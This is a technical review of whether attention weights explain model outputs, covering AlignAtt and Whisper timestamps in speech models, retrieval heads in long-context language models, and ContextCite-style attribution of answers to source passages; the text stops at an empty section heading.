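Many speech recognition and speech translation systems have the same encoder-decoder design as a text translator, but their source is audio. The encoder takes a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and turns it into a sequence of vectors. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. The decoder's cross-attention applies to these vectors. Since each vector has a known position in time, the attention weights for a token can be used to estimate when the word was spoken, as *CrisperWhisper* (2024) explains.

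Developers use cross-attention weights to add word timestamps to transcripts and to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio to continue. Both uses rely on the assumption that the weights show which part of the audio each word came from. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

### When to wait for more audio

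A simultaneous translator has to decide, after each new piece of audio, how much of its translation to output. Papi, Turchi and Negri (2023), in *AlignAtt*, introduced a rule that makes this decision from cross-attention and needs no extra training. At each update, the model drafts a translation of the audio received so far. For each token $y_i$ in the draft, the rule finds the audio position with the highest weight:

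$$\text{Align}_i = \arg\max_j \alpha_{ij}$$

If $n$ positions have arrived and $\text{Align}_i$ is one of the last $f$, the system stops before that token and waits, because a word that depends on the newest audio may change once the speaker continues.

In one English–German example with $f = 2$, the system outputs "Ich werde heute" ("today I will") but holds back the next word in the draft, "darüber" ("about it"), because it attends mostly to the last two positions. After more audio arrives, the draft continues with "über Klima sprechen" ("talk about climate") instead, so outputting "darüber" would have been a mistake. None of the new words attends mostly to the end of the audio, so the system outputs them all.

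The translation models had one encoder position for every 40 milliseconds, and the researchers varied $f$ from 2 to 14, so they treated the last 0.08 to 0.56 seconds as unreliable. Across eight target languages, AlignAtt scored, on average, within 1 BLEU point of translation with the full audio. It was up to 0.8 seconds faster than a rule that outputs only the words on which two successive drafts agree. It also scored up to 2 BLEU points higher than an earlier rule that compares the total attention on the newest positions with a threshold, so the location of the peak was more useful than the amount of attention near the end.

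AlignAtt is still in use. Macháček and Polák (2025) combined it with Whisper in *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models*. According to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Sharipov Ortega and Macháček, 2026), that system came first in the 2025 IWSLT competition for simultaneous speech translation. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček applied AlignAtt to Canary, a speech model with a billion parameters, and scored 31.7 BLEU on English–German with a delay of 3.8 seconds. Repeatedly retranslating a sliding window of audio with the same model scored 23.7, but with a delay of 2.9 seconds.

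This success is limited evidence of faithfulness, because AlignAtt uses the weights only to judge roughly whether a word's audio is close to the end. An error of a few tenths of a second in the middle of a long recording doesn't affect that judgement. The rule can also work well when the weights miss other audio that influenced the word, as long as that audio came earlier.

The same rule works in some decoder-only speech models, which have no cross-attention. Papi and Bentivogli (2026), in *DOA*, used the self-attention weights from the generated text to the audio part of the sequence. With weights averaged over all layers and heads, two off-the-shelf models translated live speech almost as well as they did with the whole recording. In one of the models, using any one of six layers alone added about a second or more of delay, and no single layer beat the averaged weights in both quality and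 speed. For text translation, Fuxa and Macháček instead selected eight heads per language pair, so there is no settled way to choose heads even for this rule.

### Word timestamps

Timestamps need more precision. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, describe the usual method of extracting them from attention weights. Each head's weights form a matrix with a row for each output token and a column for each audio position, and the matrices of the chosen heads are averaged. Dynamic time warping then finds the path through the averaged matrix that has the highest total attention without going back in time. A word's timestamps are the start and end of its section of the path. Some of the order in the result comes from the algorithm, which keeps the path moving forward even where the weights jump around.

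How accurately attention locates word boundaries in speech depends heavily on the choice of heads. Yeh and colleagues tested a Whisper model with 384 heads on recordings with hand-marked word boundaries, and counted a predicted boundary as correct if it was within 50 milliseconds of the marked one. They had the decoder process its own transcript again one letter at a time, which sharpened the attention. With letters, averaging all the heads gave an F1 score of 42.4, while averaging only the ten heads with the most concentrated attention in each recording gave 80.7. The best single head for each recording, which they could identify only from the correct boundaries, reached 90.4, about level with a conventional aligner (91.0).

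Some attention heads in Whisper track word timing very well without being trained to, but most don't. Developers who need precise timestamps now have alternatives to attention. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) trained Whisper on boundaries marked by people, so that it outputs the start and end of each word as tokens. Its average error was 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 18.2 for the best previously published system on the same recordings.

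### Attention compared with saliency

An accurate timestamp shows when a word was spoken, but the model may have chosen the word partly because of sounds before or after it. To find out which audio mattered, Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with saliency maps made by masking parts of the input.

The study used three models trained from scratch. The smallest has 125 million parameters and only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. All three have a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolution, and a transformer decoder. The test recordings were speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

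The saliency method, SPES, groups the points of a spectrogram into small patches with similar energy patterns. It sets each patch to zero with a probability of 0.5, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this 20,000 times with different random masks. For each output token, it measures how far mask $n$ moves the model's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_i^{(n)} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) \,\Big\|\, P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde{X}^{(n)})\Big)$$

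Here $X$ is the original spectrogram, $\tilde{X}^{(n)}$ is the masked one, and $y_{<i}$ is the output so far, which stays the same. Patches get high scores if masking them tends to change the probabilities a lot. Computing the maps for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the test set and saving the attention weights took about two and a half minutes. Attention weights would therefore save a lot of computing if they were a reliable substitute.

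Papi and colleagues made a second set of maps by masking the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio, again 20,000 times. Cross-attention applies to these vectors, so this comparison leaves out any mixing of information inside the encoder.

The audio saliency maps have a score for each combination of time and frequency, but attention has only one weight per time step. To compare them, the researchers kept the highest saliency score within each time step. They also rescaled the attention at each audio position so that attention sinks would not dominate. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two maps, with attention averaged over all layers and heads.

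| Task | Parameters | Correlation with audio saliency | Correlation with encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | 125M | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English recognition | 474M | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English recognition | 878M | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| English to Italian | 474M | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | 878M | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian recognition | 474M | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian recognition | 878M | 0.544 | 0.573 |
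| Italian to English | 474M | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | 878M | 0.492 | 0.633 |

The paper probably swaps the large model's two Italian averages in the last column (0.633 and 0.573). They would fit better the other way round, since the model's best single layer had a correlation of 0.619 for Italian recognition and 0.553 for translation from Italian.

For the same spoken language, the correlation between attention and audio saliency was 0.05 to 0.08 higher in recognition than in translation. The language mattered at least as much. In both larger models, the correlation was highest for transcribing English speech, lower for translating it into Italian, and marginally lower still for transcribing Italian speech. Papi and colleagues point out that English made up 84% of the training data. A difference in training data within one model can therefore affect how well attention explains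 the output about as much as a change of task.

In the smallest model, the best of the 48 heads had a correlation of 0.521 with audio saliency. Averaging the heads in the last layer gave 0.588, presumably because each head combines some of the relevant pattern with noise that the others don't share. Layer depth made a larger difference than averaging. The average for the first layer was only 0.111, and in the largest model the early layers also had much lower correlations than the later ones.

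Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging might improve timestamps too. The Whisper results support this only in part. With ordinary tokens, averaging the upper half of the layers beat the fixed set of heads in Whisper's own code (64.0 against 41.2), but with letters, averaging every head was about half as good as selecting ten. Finding timestamps and identifying the audio that influences a word may call for different heads, because a timestamp needs a precise boundary and the influential audio can extend well beyond it.

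### Is it half an explanation?

The paper's title comes from reading the correlations as percentages. Papi and colleagues write that attention accounts for 49–63% of the input's relevance and 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. However, a correlation must be squared to give the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. For example, if a saliency map is the sum of the attention map and an unrelated pattern with three times the variance, the correlation between saliency and attention is 0.5, but attention accounts for only a quarter of the variance in saliency.

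Squaring the correlations in the table gives a shared variance of about 24% to 40% for the audio and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. These estimates are slightly too low because the published correlations are averages over recordings, and the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average. Even so, "half" overstates the share for the audio in every setting.

Saliency maps hold the earlier output words fixed, so they leave out the influence of those words, which was considerable in text translation. The share of a map's variance that attention explains is therefore not the share of the reasons for an output that it explains. Timing may also account for much of the agreement between attention and the saliency maps. Most of a recording is irrelevant to any one word, so two maps can correlate well just by highlighting roughly the right moment. A comparison with a map that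 marks only when each word was spoken would show whether attention contains anything beyond timing.

In a deletion test on the smallest model, Papi and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring parts of the audio and measured the damage to the transcript. Attention scored 41.2 and the full saliency map scored 91.3, where higher is better. But when they reduced the saliency map to one value per time step, like attention, its score fell to 52.9. About three quarters of the gap between attention and the full map therefore comes from having no information about frequency. An attention weight covers all the sound at a given moment, so it can't separate a vowel from background noise.

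At equal resolution, attention looks better on the deletion test than in the correlations, scoring 78% as high as the saliency map. That percentage isn't the share of the explanation that attention captures either, because deleting random audio would also damage a transcript. Attention takes very little compute and is a reasonable way to find approximately which stretch of a recording a word came from, but it is unsuitable for finding which sound in that stretch led the model to mishear the word.

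### Context mixing in the encoder

In every row of the table, attention correlates more strongly with saliency at the encoder's output than with saliency in the audio. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing, since the encoder may move information about a sound to a different position before the decoder attends to it. In the smallest model, the correlation rises from 0.577 to 0.752, so the squared correlation rises from 33% to 57%. In the middle model's English recognition, the squared correlation rises only from 40% to 50%.

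Context mixing may not account for all of this difference. The audio maps lose detail when the researchers reduce them to one score per time step, and the encoder-output maps don't need that reduction. The masking probability also differed, at 0.5 for the audio and 0.7 for the encoder's vectors.

Between 43% and 73% of the variance remains unexplained even at the encoder's output, where context mixing in the encoder can't be the cause. This is probably partly because the attention weights leave out the value vectors and the processing in the rest of the decoder. The saliency maps may also contribute, because setting 70% of the encoder's vectors to zero gives the decoder a very unnatural input.

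*The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of context mixing. In 12 of 13 training runs of a speech recogniser, the encoder learned to output the recording backwards, so its last vectors contained the first words and the decoder attended to the vectors in reverse order. The attention weights correctly showed which vectors the decoder was using, but anyone who read them as positions in the audio would have looked in the wrong part of the recording. The reversed models still worked, but the best of them had a word error rate of 6.8% on the harder development recordings, compared with 5.8% for a normal model.

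Gradients traced back to the audio still led to the right places, and word boundaries derived from them were off by an average of 72 milliseconds in a reversed model and 56 in a normal one. The reversal never occurred when Schmitt and colleagues added CTC, a common training objective that requires the encoder's output to follow the order of the words. Papi, Turchi and Negri also trained their translation models with CTC. In a reversed model, AlignAtt would hold back the first words of a translation no matter how much audio had arrived.

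## Retrieval heads in long-context language models

The choice of heads matters as much in a large language model as it did in Whisper. Such a model may have a thousand heads and a prompt as long as a book. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing "retrieval heads", which attend to the word the model is copying from its prompt. A heat map from such a head should show where in the prompt the answer is.

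### The needle test and the retrieval score

The method for identifying retrieval heads uses the needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. According to one needle, eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend time in San Francisco. The model should not be able to answer from memory, so a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

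For each token the model generates, Wu and colleagues find the input token to which a head gives the highest weight. The head gets credit if that token is inside the needle and is the same as the generated token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ gets credit for, the retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle has ten tokens. If a head gives its highest weight to the token being copied for nine of them, it scores 0.9. The score depends only on which token gets the highest weight, so a weight of 0.2 counts as much as a weight of 0.9 if no other token gets more.

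They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. In the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models they examined, 45% to 73% of the heads scored zero. Only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head.

The share of heads that are retrieval heads probably depends on the architecture. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that differ only in how they divide the same capacity into heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others and were better at retrieving from long prompts.

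### Masking the heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models need these heads by masking them, starting with the highest-scoring ones. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less damage. As the researchers masked more retrieval heads, the model first left out part of the needle, mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Later it made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

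Masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on more realistic questions, by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference. GPT-4 wrote these questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, which the tested model could not have memorised.

The table gives fuller results from two later studies, with scores out of 100. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected heads by the amount of attention from a question to its answer, and tested them on 32,000-token prompts with eight questions each. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used shorter prompts with a random five-character code as the needle. The first three rows are from *HeadMem* and the last two are from Bayram's study.

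| Model | Heads masked | Score before | Score after | Score with random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones in every row, but the rest of the network matters too. Masking 64 random heads from the same layers lowered Llama's score by more than 30 points. Qwen2.5 still found the code 58% of the time without its retrieval heads, so either other heads can partly replace them or the detector missed some retrieval heads.

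### Reading from the prompt and answering from memory

Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on exam questions (MMLU), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue). Masking retrieval heads hardly affected the model's performance when it answered directly, but considerably reduced it when the model reasoned step by step first. In the latter case, the model overlooked important information in the question.

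The direct-answer and chain-of-thought conditions used the same model and questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers, whereas chain-of-thought reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and earlier steps.

This explanation fits the exam questions better than the word problems, whose numbers appear only in the prompt. A model of this size probably solves few such problems without writing out the steps, so its score may have been too low for masking to reduce it much. Step-by-step answers are also much longer, and a single misread number can make every later step wrong. The comparison would be more convincing with more models and with questions that the models usually get right when answering directly.

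In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on simple questions that need no supporting passage, such as which country Paris is in or what 47 plus 23 is. Disabling the heads that their method selected left performance on these questions near normal, even when the models could hardly answer questions about a passage any more.

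An attention map from retrieval heads may be a good guide to an answer the model took from the prompt but useless for one it took from memory. The map can also give some warning that an answer came from memory. Wu and colleagues noticed that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, the usual attention sink. When the model copied the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place, so a map could help a user find the source of that error.

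### The circularity in the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads by selecting heads that attend to the word being copied. With a thousand heads to choose from, some might match the copied words without contributing to the answer, so the match can't count as evidence that attention explains the answer. The causal evidence comes from masking the heads, which tests whether the answer depends on them.

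Even masking a head doesn't fully test whether its attention weights explain the output, because a head can be essential without its weights being informative. This may be true of the translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues found. A stricter test would keep the head in place and change only where it attends.

Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with its average query from a sample of other prompts. The head kept its key and value vectors, but its attention weights no longer depended on the current question. When they altered 50 heads this way, Qwen3-8B lost all ability to answer questions about a hidden passage.

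Bayram also interfered with the matching of queries and keys. Most current language models encode position by rotating pairs of entries in these vectors, some quickly and others slowly. Only the slow pairs can distinguish distant positions. Setting the 32 slowest of 128 entries to zero in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads reduced its success at finding the code from 100% to 17.5%. Setting 32 random entries to zero in the same heads reduced it only to 98%. Setting just 16 of the slow entries to zero lowered success to 88.5% and barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text. The same change in other heads from the same layers had no effect on success.

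Like the disputed experiments of 2019, these interventions change attention without retraining the model. But comparable changes to random heads or entries had little effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation, and where these heads attend does affect the answer.

### Selecting heads by the question

The retrieval score can only find heads that copy. It gives no credit to a head that attends to the right passage when the answer uses different words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. They measure how much attention the question's tokens give to a passage $d$:

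$$s_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in d} \alpha^{h}_{t \to j}$$

Here $\alpha^{h}_{t \to j}$ is the weight that token $t$ of the question $q$ gives to token $j$ of the passage in head $h$. The best heads are those that give the most attention to passages people have marked as relevant. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to find them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by the original score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the original heads did much less harm. This is surprising, since the original heads were selected on the needle test itself. Apparently a head can be important for copying a passage even if its attention doesn't peak on each copied word.

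Zhang and colleagues used these heads for re-ranking, in which a model reorders the passages that a search engine has found. They scored each passage by the total attention it receives, minus the attention it receives when the question is just "N/A". This removes attention that the passage attracts regardless of the question. In the table, the ranking score is an average over the search tasks of the BEIR benchmark, with the passages in random order. Recall is the percentage of relevant messages that the method finds in long chat histories.

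| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B, ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen2.5-7B, ranking | Qwen2.5-7B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 heads with the highest retrieval scores | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Much of the gain comes from the new score rather than from the more realistic questions. Llama's ranking score was already 46.8 when Zhang and colleagues used the needle test to select query-focused heads. Selecting heads carefully also matters less when the passages start in a sensible order. In that case, Llama scored 49.7 with query-focused heads and 48.5 with all heads, while the search engine's own order scored 38.4.

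Other methods build on the same idea. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) trains a small component to choose which heads to use for each query, and *DySCO* (2026) uses query-focused heads while the model generates its answer.

A model's attention can locate the relevant passages without showing why its answer is wrong. On a test of claims about whole books, the query-focused heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters among their top five, close to the 98.2% for a 70-billion-parameter one. When each model then judged the claims using the five chapters its own heads had ranked highest, the small model was right 24.4% of the time and the large one 74.1%.

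These weights also come from the question, before the model generates an answer. They indicate which passages the model attended to most, but not which passage each word of the answer came from.

### Paraphrased answers

Many answers require more than copying text. In the NoLiMa benchmark, for example, the model must find a hidden statement and connect it to the question by meaning. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while helping the model produce "Yuki", the name of a character the text connects with the tower, so the tokens highlighted in that head's heat map need not include the answer.

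Gema and colleagues therefore score heads by what they contribute. For the answer token $y$, the contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = u_y^\top \left(\alpha_j W_O v_j\right)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. The model uses the vector $u_y$ to compute its score for token $y$, so $\phi_j$ estimates how far the head directly raises or lowers that score. Kobayashi and colleagues had multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, and this measure takes the direction into account as well. In the paper's illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while a head with a weight of only 0.08 contributes 1.3.

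A head's overall score is its contribution from the hidden statement minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. The table shows the results after Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How they selected the heads | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
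| Retrieval score, on the usual needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the statement, minus attention to other text | 0.148 |
| Contribution from the statement, minus contribution from other text | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The original retrieval score therefore finds some relevant heads but misses the most important ones.

The fourth row is the most informative about attention because its heads were selected using only attention weights. These heads matter far more than the ones that copy. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, selecting by attention worked about as well as selecting by contribution. In Gemma-3-27B it worked better: disabling 20 heads selected by attention reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads selected by contribution. The trouble with paraphrased answers therefore comes more from requiring the attended word to match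 the output than from the attention weights. Including the value vectors, however, made the selection more reliable across models.

The method has its own circularity problem, since disabling heads that push towards the right answer might lower the score for that answer whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues checked this by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from other parts of the text. Performance stayed close to normal. But a head can also score negatively because it pushes against the answer when it attends to the hidden statement, and we wouldn't expect disabling such a head to hurt performance. Tests that weren't used to select the heads provide better evidence. Disabling the heads selected by the method in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong,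 which involves tracking objects as they move from place to place in a story.

Those results vary by model. Across six models and these two tests, removing the contribution-based heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the original copying heads did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Questions that combine passages probably need both kinds of head.

### Answers that combine passages

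When an answer depends on several passages, a heat map may highlight only the first. Ma and colleagues found that the heads they selected mostly look up the question's words in the prompt. When a question word had occurred earlier in the prompt, these heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave 9% of that word's attention to the tokens right after the earlier occurrences, compared with 0.4% for other heads.

One of the paper's tests hides a chain of five statements that pass a value from one variable to the next. The question gives the value, so searching for the question's words leads to the first statement but not the later ones. The heads selected 2,048 tokens from a 128,000-token prompt, and the selection never contained all five statements. The model scored 35.8 using that selection and 98.8 when the missing statements were added. It could follow the chain when given all five statements, but attention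 from the question did not identify all of them.

The heads don't depend entirely on shared words. On NoLiMa prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers based on the passages the heads selected scored 34.8, compared with 9.0 for a search method based on word overlap. But the heads' score fell to 5.5 at 128,000 tokens.

Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval from Within*, had more success with combined passages. They used an encoder-decoder model and ranked passages by how well the decoder's cross-attention queries matched them. For two-step questions, the answer is often in a passage that shares few words with the question, and another passage links the two. Their method ranked both passages in its top ten for 64.1% of questions, compared with 54.3% for a method that ranks passages by similarity to the question.

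Hoffer and colleagues also removed passages one at a time. The higher the model had ranked a passage, the more its removal harmed the answer. Unlike masking heads, this tests whether the highlighted part of the input mattered. It doesn't test ordinary attention weights, though, because they trained about 164,000 extra parameters on questions with known sources and scored passages by the best match for each query instead of using softmax weights.

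### Different heads for different tokens

A fixed list of retrieval heads describes what heads do on average. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads met the copying criterion for each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it for a typical token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. The overlap between two sets of heads, measured as the number in both divided by the number in either, was 0.28 for the heads that met the criterion on one token and the next. It was 0.35 for the heads that met the criterion on a token and the fixed top 20.

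An overlap of 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads, or roughly two thirds, were among the 20 on the fixed list. Nearly all the active heads must have been in the top 100, because Lin and colleagues found an overlap of 0.12 with that longer list, and the highest possible overlap between sets of 13 and 100 heads is 0.13. They take the low figure as evidence that even the longer list misses most of the active heads, but it is low because the sets differ so much in size. The active heads change from token to token, but they seem to come mostly from about a tenth of the model's heads.

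Their masking experiment is more persuasive. For each token, they ran the model once, noted which heads attended to the token it was copying, masked those heads and ran it again. The needles were random strings of characters, so the model couldn't guess them. Masking these heads lowered accuracy more than masking the same average number from the top of the fixed list. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they masked up to 20 of the active heads. Other heads from the fixed list became active in their place, but didn't make up for the loss.

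This result supports using attention to explain individual tokens. A head's weights when the model copied a token were a better guide to the head's importance for that token than its average record on hundreds of other prompts. However, the method works only for copied tokens, because it identifies the heads by comparing their attention with the output.

For questions that combine two passages, Lin and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that falls on the supporting facts, leaving out attention sinks and the most recent tokens. Masking the heads with high shares again hurt performance more than masking a fixed set. The practical benefit was less consistent. They had each model answer using only the parts of the prompt that five heads attended to, and compared a fixed set of heads with heads that a small network predicted for the current token. Using the predicted heads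 raised the F1 score from 0.510 to 0.559 in Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 0.02 in three other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set scored higher (0.539 against 0.499).

### How retrieval heads form

Retrieval heads form mainly during pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that a base model's retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 with those of versions later trained for chat or longer prompts. A list of retrieval heads from a base model is therefore a reasonable starting point for finding them in models derived from it.

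Bayram tracked the number of retrieval heads across 45 copies of OLMo-2 that its developers released from different points in its training. The number stayed at around 100 until the model had processed about 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

About 100 retrieval heads were present long before the jump, so it doesn't mark their first appearance. The finished model has only 81 to 95, depending on the test prompts, and masking 87 of them made it fail completely. Good retrieval evidently doesn't require a higher count. The jump was observed in a single training run, so other models may develop differently.

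The number of retrieval heads found also depends on the detection method. Bayram checked whether, just before the answer began, a head's highest attention weight fell anywhere in the needle, which is a less strict test than the original score. A stricter method, based on attention from the answer's tokens, selected largely different heads, with an overlap of 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5. Anyone explaining an answer by a model's retrieval heads therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

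### Training with masked heads

Developers can also use retrieval heads to improve a model. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had each model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the normal answers. Although the requests averaged only 64 tokens, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7 on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks.

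About half of that gain did not depend on retrieval heads. When the rejected answers came from a smaller model instead, the average rose to 47.5, and when they came from the same model with other heads masked, it rose to 47.2. The clearest benefits were in two tasks that require the model to refer back to particular passages:

| Source of the rejected answers | Answers with citations | Re-ranking passages |
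|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| Smaller model | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| Same model, other heads masked | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Same model, retrieval heads masked | 5.3 | 18.2 |

The training raised the retrieval scores of the masked heads by 0.051 on average and left those of the other heads almost unchanged. Citation scores remained very low, but only masking the retrieval heads improved re-ranking. This complements the masking experiments, because strengthening these heads seems to help with the kinds of task that losing them harms.

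Qwen3-8B gained only 0.9 points at the same length, slightly less than when the masked heads were chosen at random. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen3, so the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. A heat map of a few heads therefore probably leaves out more of the retrieval in Qwen3 than in Llama.

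## Tracing an answer to its source passages with attention

Retrieval heads can reveal a passage that a model is using, but a reader checking a long answer needs a score for each pairing of passage and statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task context attribution in *ContextCite*. They divide the documents in a prompt into sources, usually sentences, and score each source by its influence on a generated statement. A source can influence a statement without supporting it, for example when the model misreads it.

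### Measuring an attribution

Both of the usual measures come from ablation. Let $p(R \mid C)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original statement $R$ when the prompt contains the sources $C$. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay fixed. The first measure removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top-}k)$$

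If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the natural log of the probability drops by about 2.3. A good method produces a large drop.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the scores. The experimenter removes random sets of sources, adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of those that remain, and compares the totals with the actual probabilities:

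$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid C_v)\big\}_v,\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_i v_i \tau_i\big\}_v\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ remains and 0 if not, $C_v$ is the set of remaining sources, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation.

An LDS above zero doesn't show that a method has found anything. Suppose that the effects of removing sources simply add up, and that each source has an even chance of remaining. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual effects is then

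$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where $w_i$ is the true effect of source $i$. If only one of four sources matters, a method that gives all four the same score has a correlation of 0.5. With 100 sources, it has a correlation of 0.1. A rank correlation behaves similarly. Attention weights are never negative, so their LDS needs a comparison with random positive scores on the same data.

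The two measures can also rank different methods first. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that ContextCite had the highest LDS on two question-answering datasets, while AttriBot, which is based on removing one source at a time, produced the largest drop when the top source was removed. Single removals miss information that more than one sentence contains. *Jevidence* (2026) uses a measure with the same weakness. It divides the drop from removing a method's first choice by the largest drop from any single removal. The measure counts only questions where at least one removal visibly changes the answer, so it leaves out many questions with repeated evidence.

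### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates each source's effect by rerunning the model many times on the same example. Each run keeps a random subset of the sources and records the probability $p$ of the original statement. ContextCite converts $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per source, which serves as that source's attribution score.

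In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each one alone.

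Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs per example, their method, ContextCite, matched or beat gradients, text similarity, removing one sentence at a time, and attention. The attention baseline averaged the weights over all heads and layers, then summed them within each sentence. It came close to ContextCite in Llama but did poorly in Phi. The task can't explain that difference, because both models did the same tasks and were scored with the same measures.

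ContextCite is a reference method, not a ground truth. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing the three segments it ranked highest lowered the average log-likelihood of the answer by 0.80, compared with 0.92 for a method that chooses its ablations adaptively and 0.11 for random removal. ContextCite requires only the probability of a given answer, not access to the model's internals, but it needs dozens of extra runs for every new answer.

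### One coefficient per head

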